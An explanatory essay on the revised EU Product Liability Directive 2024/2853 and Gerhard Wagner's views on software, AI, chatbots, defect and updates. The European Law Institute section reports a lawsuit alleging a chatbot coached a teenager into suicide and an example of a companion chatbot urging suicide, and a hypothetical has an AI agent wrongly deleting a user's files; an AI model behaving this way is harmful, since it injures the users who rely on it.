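# Gerhard Wagner on the revised EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853

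## The directive and Wagner's principle that liability follows control

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 is the European Union's product liability law. It makes manufacturers, and certain others in the supply chain, pay for harm caused by defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and, unlike that directive, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person who sues under it must prove that the product was defective, that damage of a listed kind occurred, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective when it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The new rules apply to products placed on the market (first supplied in the EU in the course of business) or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers earlier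 products, so courts will apply both laws for years.

Gerhard Wagner is professor of private law, commercial law, and law and economics at Humboldt University Berlin. He has written about the reform since the European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and in April 2026 he advised the German parliament on how to write it into national law.

The listed kinds of damage are death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Damage to the defective product itself and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes are excluded. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, his written opinion for parliament, called it absurd that, after a crash caused by a defective product, the owner of a private car can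 claim under the product liability act while the owner of a delivery van must rely on general tort law.

### From 1985 to the German act of 2026

The 1985 directive took about a decade to negotiate, from a first draft in 1976. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, says the dispute was over whether liability should require fault, meaning careless or intentional wrongdoing, or be strict, meaning that fault does not matter. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge, wanted strict liability. He took the idea from Roger Traynor, a California Supreme Court judge who argued in a 1944 case about an exploding soda bottle that a manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost over all buyers through the price. Industry warned of a flood of claims. The result was a compromise, strict in name but softened by provisions such as a defence for undiscoverable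 defects, a 500-euro deduction from property claims and an option for member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

The revision abolished the deduction and the cap, and it met almost no resistance. The Commission published its proposal in September 2022, the EU institutions reached agreement at the end of 2023, and the directive is dated 23 October 2024. Wagner finds industry's silence mysterious and offers two guesses. One is that the flood of claims had never come. The other is that Europe now imports much of its consumer electronics, tools and toys from China and other non-EU countries, so European trade associations had little reason to fight for manufacturers who were mostly not their members.

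Member states must transpose the directive, meaning enact its rules in their own law, by 9 December 2026. Germany has already done so. The federal government introduced its bill on 25 February as the first full reform of German product liability law since 1989 (Bundesregierung 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Parliament announced a vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that month (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog article by an Austrian software developer (Januschewsky 2026).

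Austria is late in transposing the directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October and consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky could still find no government bill. Because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, people injured in Austria will have to rely on the 1988 act until a new one exists. The courts must read the 1988 act in the light of the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

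### What Wagner has said about the reform, and when

Wagner has viewed the directive favourably throughout. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), he welcomed the Commission's proposal as "a great leap forward" that might become a benchmark worldwide. He was less enthusiastic about the accompanying proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which the EU has since dropped, and asked whether anybody needed it. In 2023 he published an article on each proposal in the German journal *JuristenZeitung*.

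By 2024 the text was nearly final. Wagner now described it as a new legal framework "built on coherent principles" rather than a patched-up version of the old one, and thought its importance hard to overestimate. But he regretted that the lawmakers had not found time to reconsider the foundations. They kept consumer protection as a guiding idea, which leaves business property to national law, so each country must run two systems of product liability side by side. In 2025 he wrote again about the directive in the insurance law journal *Versicherungsrecht*, and about access to evidence in the business law journal *ZIP*.

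In his 2026 opinion, Wagner mostly discusses the German bill, and praises its drafters for rearranging the directive's rules to suit German legislative tradition instead of copying them out. He comments only briefly on the directive itself, saying that anyone who thinks it burdens companies too heavily should have said so in Brussels, and that it is now too late. At the committee hearing three days after parliament received the opinion, he called the directive a very successful piece of legislation overall, and the first reform of product liability by a major jurisdiction in response to digitalisation (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung*, 2026). But he added that its detailed merits were no longer the committee's business. The articles of 2022 and 2024 are better evidence of what he thinks of the directive.

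Courts could have made part of the reform without a legislature by interpreting the 1985 text to include software. That text covered "all movables" and electricity, and in 2024 Wagner saw much to be said for reading it this way, treating electricity as an example of intangible goods more generally. Courts would probably have struggled more with defects that arise after sale, because the 1985 law tied the defect to the moment when the product went into circulation. Holding online sales platforms liable, as the new directive does in some cases, would have been harder still.

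### Why the manufacturer should pay

These texts share the principle that liability should follow control over risk. The argument starts from the difference between a conventional program, which executes a script written beforehand, and an autonomous system, which works out its response in the situation it meets. Wagner argued in 2022 that an autonomous system therefore determines for itself how much care it takes, with hardly any influence from its user. Only the manufacturer keeps considerable influence, because it programmed the system and usually continues to change it through updates. On this view, whether the technology deserves the name "artificial intelligence" is legally irrelevant.

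His standard example is the self-driving car. The driver of an ordinary car sets its speed and direction. In an autonomous car the driver becomes a passenger, and nobody expects bus passengers to pay for the bus's accidents. The manufacturer must even prevent the former driver from interfering, because allowing it would be far too dangerous.

Wagner also argues that liability should fall on whoever controls the risk, so that they have an incentive to reduce it. The manufacturer decides on safety features and on how the product behaves, and in doing so weighs the cost of each precaution against its benefit. Suppose a better sensor adds 200 euros to the cost of each car and would prevent accidents costing 300 euros per car. A manufacturer that has to pay for the accidents will fit the sensor, but one that doesn't will save 200 euros by leaving it out, and other people will bear the loss. So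 if control over the risk has moved to the manufacturer, the manufacturer should be liable.

The directive applies the same idea in its detailed rules. In 2024, Wagner used the phrase "No control, no liability" to describe the rule that a firm is not liable for the result when someone connects its digital service to a product without the firm's consent.

Wagner's argument depends heavily on his claim about the purpose of product liability. Traynor and Taschner saw product liability as a kind of insurance. On that view, control matters less than the ability to buy cover cheaply and pass on the premium, which a hospital or a haulage company can do about as well as a software developer. Wagner himself put the point conditionally in 2022: if the aim is to prevent harm, there is no reason to make operators (those who use or run a system) strictly liable. Readers who care more that victims are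 paid quickly, no matter by whom, have not yet been given a reason to exempt operators from strict liability.

The claim about control is also strongest for self-driving cars, where a passenger chooses little beyond the destination. A company keeps considerable control over an AI agent when it gives the agent access to its accounts, writes the agent's instructions and decides which actions need human approval. The principle still applies in such cases, but it supports holding both the manufacturer and the operator liable, because they share control.

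### Parliament's plan for operators

The main rival proposal came from the European Parliament, which in October 2020 called for a regulation imposing strict liability on the operators of high-risk AI systems, including autonomous vehicles. Wagner describes the plan as extending to AI a modified version of German traffic law, under which the keeper of a car is liable for accidents regardless of fault. It covered both the "frontend" operator, who controlled the system in use and benefited from it, and the "backend" operator, who was more or less the manufacturer, provided that it kept supplying data and services after the sale. The product liability directive was to take priority for backend operators, but scholars disagreed about whether this excluded claims under the new regulation or only made them secondary.

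The Commission instead reformed the law on manufacturers, after some disagreement between its justice and internal market departments. Wagner welcomed this "emphatically and without reservations". He argued that people should not bear strict liability for harm they cannot prevent by taking more care, and that users of autonomous systems are losing the ability to prevent it. Tightening the law against these users would, in his view, be counterproductive.

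Wagner also criticized a proposal in a 2017 parliamentary resolution to make the machine itself a legal person that victims could sue. Such an "ePerson" would have no money of its own. If the law required it to hold capital or insurance, the manufacturer or the operator would have to provide the funds, so the ePerson would only pass their money along. It would also harm victims, who would bear any loss above its capital or insurance limit.

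One objection to exempting operators from strict liability is that accidents depend on how much a system is used and where, as well as on how safe it is. An autonomous van that covers 100,000 kilometres a year will hit more cyclists than an identical van that covers 10,000, and the manufacturer doesn't plan the routes. Legal economists call this amount of use the "activity level", as distinct from the level of care, and strict liability would give operators a reason to limit it.

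Wagner concedes that the operator can reduce accidents in this way. He replies that a manufacturer who has to pay for the accidents will charge more for heavier use, so the operator bears the cost through the price. Motor insurers already price their policies like this.

This answer works well for how much a product is used, at least when the manufacturer can meter use, as with a connected car or software that customers rent by the month or pay for by the task. It works less well for a one-off sale, and it is weakest on where the product is used. The developer of a diagnostic program may know how many scans it has read without knowing that one clinic uses it on children, for whom nobody tested it, and a price per scan does nothing to discourage that clinic in particular.

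Fault-based liability has to cover such cases, and Wagner relies on it. He stresses that under the Commission's approach, operators remain liable for their own carelessness and under existing national rules on strict liability. In Germany those rules include the liability of a car's keeper, which a 2021 statute expressly preserved for autonomous vehicles. So under German law, the person he compares to a bus passenger pays for the car's accidents, at least initially, if he or she is its keeper. Wagner presents this as reassurance that victims have someone to sue. But taken strictly, the bus comparison would count against the existing rule as much as against Parliament's plan.

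### Damages afterwards or duties in advance

Product liability applies after damage has occurred, whereas the EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties in advance, primarily on providers of AI systems and secondarily on their users. The incentive argument favours liability over advance regulation for decisions about design. In Wagner's 2024 account, manufacturers already compare design options, and product liability makes them include the full costs of accidents in that comparison. Officials therefore do not have to know which precautions are worth their cost in each product.

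Regulators who write a rule in advance have to know which precautions are worthwhile, or else use general terms. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. A developer learns little from this about whether another month of testing is worth the money. Technical standards can fill in some of the detail, but they take years to write and the systems change in the meantime. A court hearing a damages claim also has to judge what was appropriate, but it can look at an actual accident and ask about the particular precaution that would have prevented it.

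Liability also gives manufacturers a financial reason to remove dangers they discover that the regulator missed. Wagner points out that under national tort law, meeting the public-law standard does not by itself protect a company from liability. He applies the same reasoning to products, which can be defective even if they comply with safety law.

But liability works less well when nobody sues or nobody can pay. A small developer whose software injures thousands of people goes bankrupt, and the prospect of damages beyond its assets gives it no further reason to take care. A small harm to each of a million users may never reach a court. The directive's list of harms also leaves some out, such as discrimination by a hiring system, though the AI Act's duties do apply to such systems. Wagner accepted in 2026 that the directive will not cover part of the damage from AI, particularly violations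 of personality rights. For those he proposed general tort law, which also imposes liability after the event.

### Whom to sue when the developer is outside the EU

Liability creates an incentive only for someone a court can reach, so Article 8 of the directive gives the injured person a series of defendants. The manufacturer is always liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that went into the product with the main manufacturer's consent. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

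If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer and the authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer. If there is neither, the claimant can sue the company that stores, packs and dispatches the goods. Distributors, and online platforms that look to the average consumer like the seller, are liable only if they fail to name one of these defendants, or their own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. Rupert Bellinghausen, who defends companies in such cases and spoke for the German Bar Association at the April 2026 hearing, welcomed the arrangement. According to the Bundestag transcript, he used the shopping platform Temu as an example and expected that a victim would now nearly always find someone to hold liable.

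None of these substitutes controls the design of the product. Wagner made this point in 2024, writing that importers and dealers may have had no chance to spot the defect and that storage firms and platforms have nothing to do with it. The substitutes are liable because the injured person can reach them. Their liability affects the manufacturer, who does control the design, only indirectly, if they can recover the money from the manufacturer or refuse to deal with careless ones.

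For AI, the representative may matter more than the importer. A developer in California or Shenzhen that sells access over the internet ships nothing, so there may be no importer to sue. EU product safety law requires non-EU manufacturers to name a representative as a contact for the authorities, and the directive now exposes that representative to damages claims as well. Wagner doubts that representatives will be able to pay. They often act for many foreign manufacturers, and their finances are reportedly not always sound, even though the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 already requires them to have appropriate means. He suggested, as he had in *Versicherungsrecht* the year before, that Germany require them to carry liability insurance up to a minimum sum. He thinks EU law would probably allow this.

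Two consumer organisations raised the same worry at the hearing, and one warned of representatives that are mere letterbox companies. Neither they nor Wagner gave figures, so the size of the problem is unknown. Compulsory insurance would at least give an insurer a reason to ask what the representative's clients are selling. But it would share the weakness Wagner found in the ePerson, because the victim would bear any loss above the minimum sum unless a court could reach the manufacturer. According to the Bundestag transcript, Felix Methmann of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations wanted to go further and asked for collective compensation schemes for people left with nobody to sue.

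## Software, services and information: what the directive covers

Product liability can depend on a manufacturer's control over a program only if the program counts as a product. The 1985 directive defined products as "all movables", which left it unclear whether software was included. The German version used the term "movable things", and in the German Civil Code things are physical objects. The directive also included electricity, which could be read either as an example of intangible goods in general or as the only exception.

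For a long time, commentators argued that software on a storage medium such as a floppy disk was a product because the disk was one. Wagner wrote in 2024 that this argument had never been convincing, and it became irrelevant once people downloaded their software. Lawyers widely agreed that manufacturers were liable for faulty software built into their devices. If faulty engine software makes a car dangerous, for example, the car itself is defective. There was more doubt about programs sold on their own and about firms that write software for other companies' devices.

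Article 4(1) of the new directive ends the dispute by listing software as a product, along with electricity and digital manufacturing files (the templates for 3D printing). Software is covered whether the customer gets it on a disk, as a download or by subscription. On Wagner's reading, it is also covered if it stays on the manufacturer's servers and processes data that the customer sends in. He relies on the 2001 *Veedfald* judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of directives is final. In that case, the court applied the old directive to a defective fluid that a hospital had made for treating patients and had never sold.

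### Bespoke software, open source and related services

In 2022 Wagner thought the Commission might be going too far too quickly. Courts extend a legal concept case by case and learn as they go, whereas a legislature that adds "software" to a definition covers all software at once. He suggested starting with standard software, which firms distribute "like a product". Bespoke software, which a programmer writes to one customer's specifications, could count as a service for the time being. He warned that product liability might otherwise "invade" the service sector, because under *Veedfald* a firm that analyses its customers' data with its own software would be liable as a manufacturer.

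The lawmakers did not take up the suggestion, and by 2024 Wagner had concluded that the text does not allow it. So a two-person firm that writes a dosing program for a single hospital is a manufacturer, and a patient injured by the program can sue the firm. But makers of bespoke software are liable chiefly for personal injury, because their customers are mostly businesses and the directive does not cover damage to property or data that a business uses only for its work.

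Small software companies also get some relief when another manufacturer builds their program into its product. The two can agree that if the manufacturer has to pay damages, it will not recover the money from the software company. In 2026 Wagner advised the German parliament to make clear that companies can use standard contract terms for this agreement.

The directive exempts open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist is therefore not liable, but a company that sells a package containing the hobbyist's module is liable for the whole package, including that module. Wagner had asked for an explicit exemption in 2022, because the Commission's proposal mentioned one only in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles. Two years later he thought tidier definitions would have made the exemption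 unnecessary, since the directive is aimed at commercial supply anyway.

The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a "related service" as a component of the product. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If the navigation system works perfectly but the traffic data wrongly show a closed bridge as open, and a driver is injured as a result, the company that supplies the data is liable as a component manufacturer. The manufacturer of the navigation system is also liable, provided it supplied the data or consented to the connection.

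Wagner welcomed this in 2022 but did not want it to go much further. He thought, for example, that a smartphone manufacturer should not be liable for the content of apps that the owner installs. In 2024 he noted that, because the final text allows a program to be a product by itself, a service connected only to a program can also be a related service. He thought it would be interesting to see how far this would go.

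### Wrong advice from a newspaper and from a chatbot

Traffic data are a kind of information, and information in general is not a product. The CJEU decided this in 2021 in *Krone*, which concerned wrong health advice in a newspaper article. The court held that the advice fell outside the 1985 directive even though it was printed in a physical newspaper. It relied mainly on the distinction between products and services. Wagner observed in 2026 that this argument has become shaky now that the directive covers some services.

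The result still holds because, under recital 13, information is not a product and product liability does not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The recital also excludes "the mere source code of software", which puzzled Wagner in 2024, since all software runs on source code. He proposed reading the whole exclusion as limited to pure information. The directive would then not cover an e-book that repeated the advice from *Krone* or a smartphone app that gave wrong advice about edible mushrooms.

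In his 2026 opinion, Wagner applied this to chatbots, naming ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He concluded that users whose health suffers because a chatbot gave them grossly wrong medical advice have no claim under product liability law.

Wagner also thinks the law is right on this point. A court decides whether a product is defective by examining its safety, but to decide whether a statement was wrongful, it may have to weigh freedom of expression and information against the rights of the person the statement harms. Wagner thinks that weighing does not belong in the concept of defect. In 2024 he credited the argument to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Krone*, and in 2026 to Advocate General Hogan, who had advised the Court in that case.

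The free speech argument for excluding information is convincing when a chatbot spreads lies about a politician or reveals somebody's illness, but the exclusion is hardly needed there because the directive does not compensate harm to reputation or privacy. In the medical case, the user suffers harm to health, which the directive does cover, and it is hard to see what free speech interest a developer has in stating the wrong dose.

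However, developers who had to pay for harmful answers might stop their chatbots from answering medical questions at all, and people would lose the good answers too. A court could consider this when deciding how much safety the public is entitled to expect, because the test of defect does not require perfection.

### The European Law Institute's answer

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about AI-generated text. The institute is an independent body in Vienna that makes recommendations on European law. It took up the subject because of American lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies, including one by parents who allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. Similar cases are likely to reach European courts.

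The European Law Institute classifies a chatbot as a product or a service according to who uses the software. A taxi company uses its car to provide a service to the passenger, whereas someone who buys a car uses it themselves. The institute proposes four criteria for identifying the user of software: who chooses the program for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts, and who mainly checks the output. All four point to the consumer in the case of a companion chatbot, which people use to relieve loneliness, so it would "clearly qualify as a product". The institute calls its test tentative until the CJEU rules. In one of its examples, a companion chatbot strongly suggests suicide to a user, who attempts it and is severely injured. The provider is potentially liable as the chatbot's manufacturer.

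The European Law Institute is less sure about social media, where choosing and ordering posts may be part of a service. It sees two other ways to bring a platform under the directive. The platform might be liable as the manufacturer of software it developed for its own use, by extension from *Veedfald*. Or the service people reach through an app might be a related service of that app, the possibility Wagner noticed in 2024. The institute leaves both questions to the CJEU and accepts that the second argument may be far-fetched.

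In discussing *Krone*, Wagner distinguishes between information that a system merely displays and information that it generates. His examples involve a horseradish poultice that should stay on the skin for eight minutes. If a user mistypes this as eight hours and a platform shows the post unchanged, the platform has the same protection as a newspaper. If an AI system composes the recipe from various sources and arrives at eight hours by itself, the provider is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system. *Krone* also does not protect the provider if the system has wrongly learned to prefer long treatment times and picks the one bad recipe among many correct ones.

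Wagner and the European Law Institute agree that a chatbot runs on software and that a newspaper's advice is not a product, but they disagree about the text a chatbot generates. Wagner considers it information like any other, while the institute considers it a result of how the product works. The recital can support either view. Its statement about information is general, but its examples are media files and e-books, which somebody wrote or recorded beforehand.

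The institute's reading seems more workable. Recital 13 names AI systems as software, and many of them can do harm only through the information they produce. The institute's other examples include a hospital system that wrongly classifies a tissue sample as free of cancer and an app that wrongly tells a user not to worry about a patch of skin. If such findings were mere information, diagnostic software could hardly ever be defective. Wagner was writing about chatbots and might well treat diagnostic programs differently. But he would then have to distinguish the two, which would be hard in the case of a chatbot that also examines photographs of skin.

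A claimant who won this point could still lose the case. According to the European Law Institute, national courts will have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot never encourages suicide. National law also largely governs causation where the software only prompted a decision the victim then made.

### The harms that count

The injured person must also have suffered a kind of harm that the directive lists. Damage to mental health counts only if it is medically recognised and certified and affects the person's general state of health, so ordinary anxiety is not enough. Property used partly for business still qualifies, so the directive covers a house with an office in it if a defective smart thermostat damages the house. But data used for any professional purpose are excluded. As the European Law Institute points out, the directive also covers only the destruction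 or corruption of data, not a leak.

The directive does not cover harm to privacy and dignity. It also excludes purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data, such as savings lost through flawed investment software. In 2024 Wagner thought that including privacy and dignity would have been a serious mistake, though he conceded that it might look attractive in a law for the digital age. He objected because of the problem of free speech, and because these rights are relatively new and their scope differs widely between countries.

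Wagner objects that covering financial loss would upset contracts, in which the parties have already settled who bears which risk. Such liability could also have no natural limit. In 2022 he quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who warned in 1931 of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

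The AI Liability Directive, the companion proposal of 2022, would have reached some of these harms. It would have helped people suing under national fault-based law, without creating any new claims. A court could have ordered the provider or professional user of a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence, and presumed fault if they refused. Once fault was established, the court could in certain cases also have presumed that the fault had influenced what the system did. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused the harm.

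Wagner found in 2022 that the proposal largely duplicated the product liability directive. He expected it to play no role in claims against manufacturers over injury or damage to private property. That left claims over business property, purely financial loss and personality rights (the German legal term for privacy, dignity and similar interests). He thought the proposal could do some good if, for example, speech software insulted members of a group. But courts would have had to combine it with the duties in the AI Act and with national tort law, and he judged the result "certainly not nothing, but also not much". He also disliked a clause requiring the Commission to consider strict liability for operators after five years, and thought that reviving that idea would have been the worst of all possible outcomes.

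The Commission officially withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to the European Law Institute, which cites the notice in the EU's Official Journal. Wagner wrote in 2026 that the EU had been right to abandon it. But relying on general tort law instead, as he proposes for personality rights, makes it harder for victims to prove their claims. The product liability directive gives someone defamed by a chatbot no help with evidence, and a second directive will now not provide it either. Wagner proposes a right to evidence in all civil cases, which German law does not yet provide.

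### Business property and business data

Wagner's main complaint is that the directive excludes damage to property used only for business, such as the delivery van in his crash example. The manufacturer cannot know in advance whether its product will hit a private car or a van, and the difference has nothing to do with the cause of the accident. In 2022, Wagner wanted the Commission to drop the exclusion. When the Commission only narrowed it, from property not used mainly for private purposes to property used exclusively for business, he turned to the member states.

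In 2024 Wagner urged member states to consider extending the directive's rules to business property, and he was confident that they were allowed to. France had done so under the 1985 directive, and the CJEU had accepted this in 2009. He found further support in Article 3 of the new directive, which forbids member states to offer a different level of protection to "consumers and other natural persons" but does not mention companies.

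By 2026 Wagner still favoured extending liability to business property but doubted that this was lawful. He now relied on a 2002 judgment in which the CJEU rejected a comparable French provision because countries may depart from the directive only where it authorises them to. The new directive contains no such authorisation for business property, so he found it understandable that the German bill kept the exclusion. If he was right in 2024 that the later judgment dealt with business property itself, his doubts may be too strong. But his argument from Article 3 was never complete, because natural persons can also own business property, as a self-employed plumber with a van does.

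Wagner also changed his mind about the policy on business data. In 2022 he called their exclusion "particularly dysfunctional", because those who lose money when data disappear are mostly businesses. In 2026 he welcomed the German bill's restriction to private data. He wrote that covering business data would expose manufacturers to very large risks that are hard to assess, for instance when malware takes over a product and destroys a company's files. He preferred to wait for court decisions and rely on fault-based liability in the meantime.

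In both years, Wagner started from the fact that the largest losses are in business data, but he drew opposite conclusions. The earlier conclusion fits his general theory better. If manufacturers are to weigh the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent, liability should above all cover the largest losses. Uncertainty about the size of the risk is a reason for caution, but he does not explain why it outweighs the argument he made in 2022.

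In a hypothetical case, Anna owns a small catering company and keeps its customer database in the same online account as her family's photographs. She asks an AI agent, which she rents by the month, to remove duplicate files. A defect causes it to delete everything, and there is no backup. Under the directive, the agent is a product even though it runs on its developer's servers.

The photographs are private data, so Anna can claim for them, but she will probably get little. As Wagner noted in 2022, losing such pictures can be very painful without costing any money, and the German bill does not compensate for the pain. She would do better with deleted e-books, because under the bill she could claim the price of new copies even if she never bought any.

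Rebuilding the database costs 40,000 euros, which the company cannot recover under the directive. It must rely on its contract with the developer or on national tort law, and German lawyers disagree about whether that law protects data in the same way as property. If Anna had also used some of the photographs on the company's website, she would have no claim under the directive for those either.

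Suppose Anna had instead asked a chatbot, and it had told her to type a command that deleted the account. On Wagner's view of chatbot advice, the wrong command would seem to be information, so she would have no product liability claim, even for the photographs. On the European Law Institute's view, the chatbot generated the command, so she could still claim if she proved that the chatbot was defective and the defect caused the loss.

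## Defect, updates and risks nobody could have known

Anna can recover damages for her photographs only if the AI agent was defective. Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is the same for all products, and lawyers usually apply it by distinguishing three kinds of defect.

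A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's specifications, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect lies in the specifications, so every unit has it. A warning defect is missing or misleading information about a product's dangers. Under recital 31 of the Council of the EU's text, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable misuse, for example by children or by machine operators whose concentration lapses.

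### Strict liability with a negligence test inside it

Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. The court compares the unit that caused the harm with the manufacturer's specifications. If the unit falls short, the manufacturer is liable, even if nobody could have foreseen the flaw or prevented it with care. The exploding soda bottle in Traynor's 1944 case had a manufacturing defect, and Taschner defended the 1985 directive as strict by arguing that such defects were the main category in Europe. Wagner replied in 2024 that this is not true today. Quality controls have made manufacturing defects rare, and the cases are so simple that most settle out of court.

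Software should make manufacturing defects even rarer. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a fault in an AI system is almost always a fault in its design or in what the developer told users about it. A court has no specification to compare the product with when judging such faults, so it must decide for itself how safe the product should have been.

Recital 2 of the directive calls the regime "liability without fault". Wagner thinks this label doesn't decide the matter, because scholars and courts must classify a liability rule by looking at what it requires. In 2024 he concluded that product liability is a hybrid. It is strict in that the court examines the product, not the manufacturer's conduct or state of mind, but the concept of defect contains "the better part of the negligence analysis". In *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, Wagner (2025) measures defect against the safety measures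 a reasonable manufacturer would have taken beforehand to prevent harm from its product, which is nearly the test courts use for negligence.

Wagner infers from several provisions that manufacturers are liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable at the relevant time. Under these provisions, the court considers reasonably foreseeable uses, it may not call a product defective merely because a better one exists, and the manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect.

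The regime still helps victims in ways that negligence does not. They do not have to find out which engineer or manager was careless, and the company cannot defend itself by arguing that its staff did their best. Liability is strictest for the importers, dealers and platforms that stand in for the manufacturer.

### Weighing precautions against accidents

There are two competing tests for how safe a design must be. The consumer-expectations test requires the level of safety that consumers are entitled to expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a precaution that would have prevented the harm was worth its cost. The wording of Article 7 suggests the consumer-expectations test, and recital 30 refers to the expectations of "the public at large", but Wagner argues for the risk-utility test.

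In his fullest statement of the argument, from 2022, Wagner says that a court can't determine expectations by survey. Most people expect products to be "safe" but have never considered how safe, or how much more they would pay for safety. Complete safety is neither possible nor affordable. A judge who asks what the public is *entitled* to expect must therefore decide which precautions are reasonable, and Wagner sees no way to do that without comparing costs and benefits.

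For example, a company might sell 100,000 kitchen robots that, without a touch-sensitive sleeve on the arm, will injure 60 people over their working life, at an average loss of 120,000 euros per person. The sleeve would prevent 50 of these injuries and so avoid losses of 6 million euros. If it costs 40 euros per robot, or 4 million in total, a reasonable manufacturer would fit it, and a robot without one has a design defect. If it costs 75 euros per robot, or 7.5 million in total, it costs more than the losses it would avoid. A robot without a sleeve is then not defective for that reason, even though the robots would still injure 60 people.

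For risks that no reasonable precaution would remove, Wagner also weighs the product's benefits against the cost of making it plus the harm it causes. If the robots without sleeves cost 80 million euros to make, injuries bring the total to 87.2 million. The design passes if the robots are worth 100 million to their buyers, but if they are worth only 85 million, the company should not sell them.

A rule that made the company pay for every injury, whether or not the product was defective, would lead to the same decision about the sleeve. The company would fit it at 40 euros. At 75 euros it would leave it out and pay the 7.2 million, because the sleeve would cost 7.5 million and save only 6 million. But under that rule the company would bear the remaining losses, whereas under the risk-utility test the injured people do. Courts would also not need to work out what the sleeve costs or how many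 injuries it prevents.

Courts disagree about which test to apply. Most American states use the risk-utility test. The German Federal Court of Justice has adopted it for design defects, and the English High Court leaned towards it in 2016, when the UK was still in the EU. But in judgments of 2012 and 2013, France's highest civil court refused to weigh risks against benefits when deciding whether medicines were defective. The CJEU had not settled the question when the EU replaced the 1985 directive.

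The new text doesn't settle the question either. Article 7 lists nine circumstances for courts to consider, and the cost of precautions is not among them, although the list is expressly incomplete. Recital 30 also points to a stricter approach for especially risky products such as life-sustaining medical devices. A court may find such a device defective without proof that it was itself faulty, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Even so, Wagner is probably right that judges will consider cost in ordinary design cases, whatever they call the test, because it is hard to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a kitchen robot to be without some idea of what a safer one would cost.

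In AI cases, it is often hard to say what the alternative design would have been. Perhaps nobody knows whether another month of testing would have revealed a particular failure. Anna's case is easier because her agent could have asked her to confirm before it emptied the account. That would have cost the developer almost nothing and saved the photographs and the customer database.

### Systems that learn and systems open to attack

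The directive adds several circumstances to the test for defect to account for digital products. Courts must consider how the ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects a product. They must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, as in a smart home. Wagner noted in 2022 that courts already looked at such interactions. A German court, for example, had held a motorcycle manufacturer liable for an accident caused by a fairing the owner had added.

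Recital 32 goes further on products that learn. Under it, people may legitimately expect a product's software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, and "consequently" a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. This is hard to reconcile with Wagner's view that liability covers only foreseeable harm. If a household robot learns a dangerous shortcut that no reasonable developer could have predicted, the developer is liable on a literal reading of the recital but may not be on Wagner's account.

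Courts must also consider safety requirements for cybersecurity. Wagner said in 2022 that a digital product is defective if it lacks "the necessary security against hacker attacks". If a hacker exploits such a weakness to make the kitchen robot hit someone, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker. The manufacturer may owe less, or nothing, if the victim negligently failed to install an available update.

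### From the moment of sale to the end of control

Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product by the safety people could expect when the manufacturer put it into circulation. After that, a carrier might damage it, an owner might neglect it, and its parts would wear out. Wagner explains the rule by the principle that liability follows control, because the manufacturer could do nothing about the product once it had left the factory.

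Manufacturers can now change products remotely for years after selling them. So if the manufacturer retains control after the sale, Article 7(2)(e) moves the relevant time for assessing defectiveness to when the product leaves that control. Article 4(5) defines control broadly. It covers changes that the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to, and also the mere ability to supply updates, so a company that can still update a robot controls it even if it has never done so.

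Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a related service, software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that these are within its control. In an example from recital 50, a company markets a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another firm's website. If a defect in the app causes damage, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer.

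Wagner argued in 2022 that a later standard of safety should apply only to the update, and that courts should still judge unchanged hardware by the standard at the time of sale. If a manufacturer sold a car in 2027 and sent it new driving software in 2031, the software would have to meet the expectations of 2031, but the brakes only those of 2027. He based this argument on a provision of the Commission's proposal that withheld the defence only for defects due to software updates or upgrades. The adopted Article 11(2)(b) works the same way but covers software generally.

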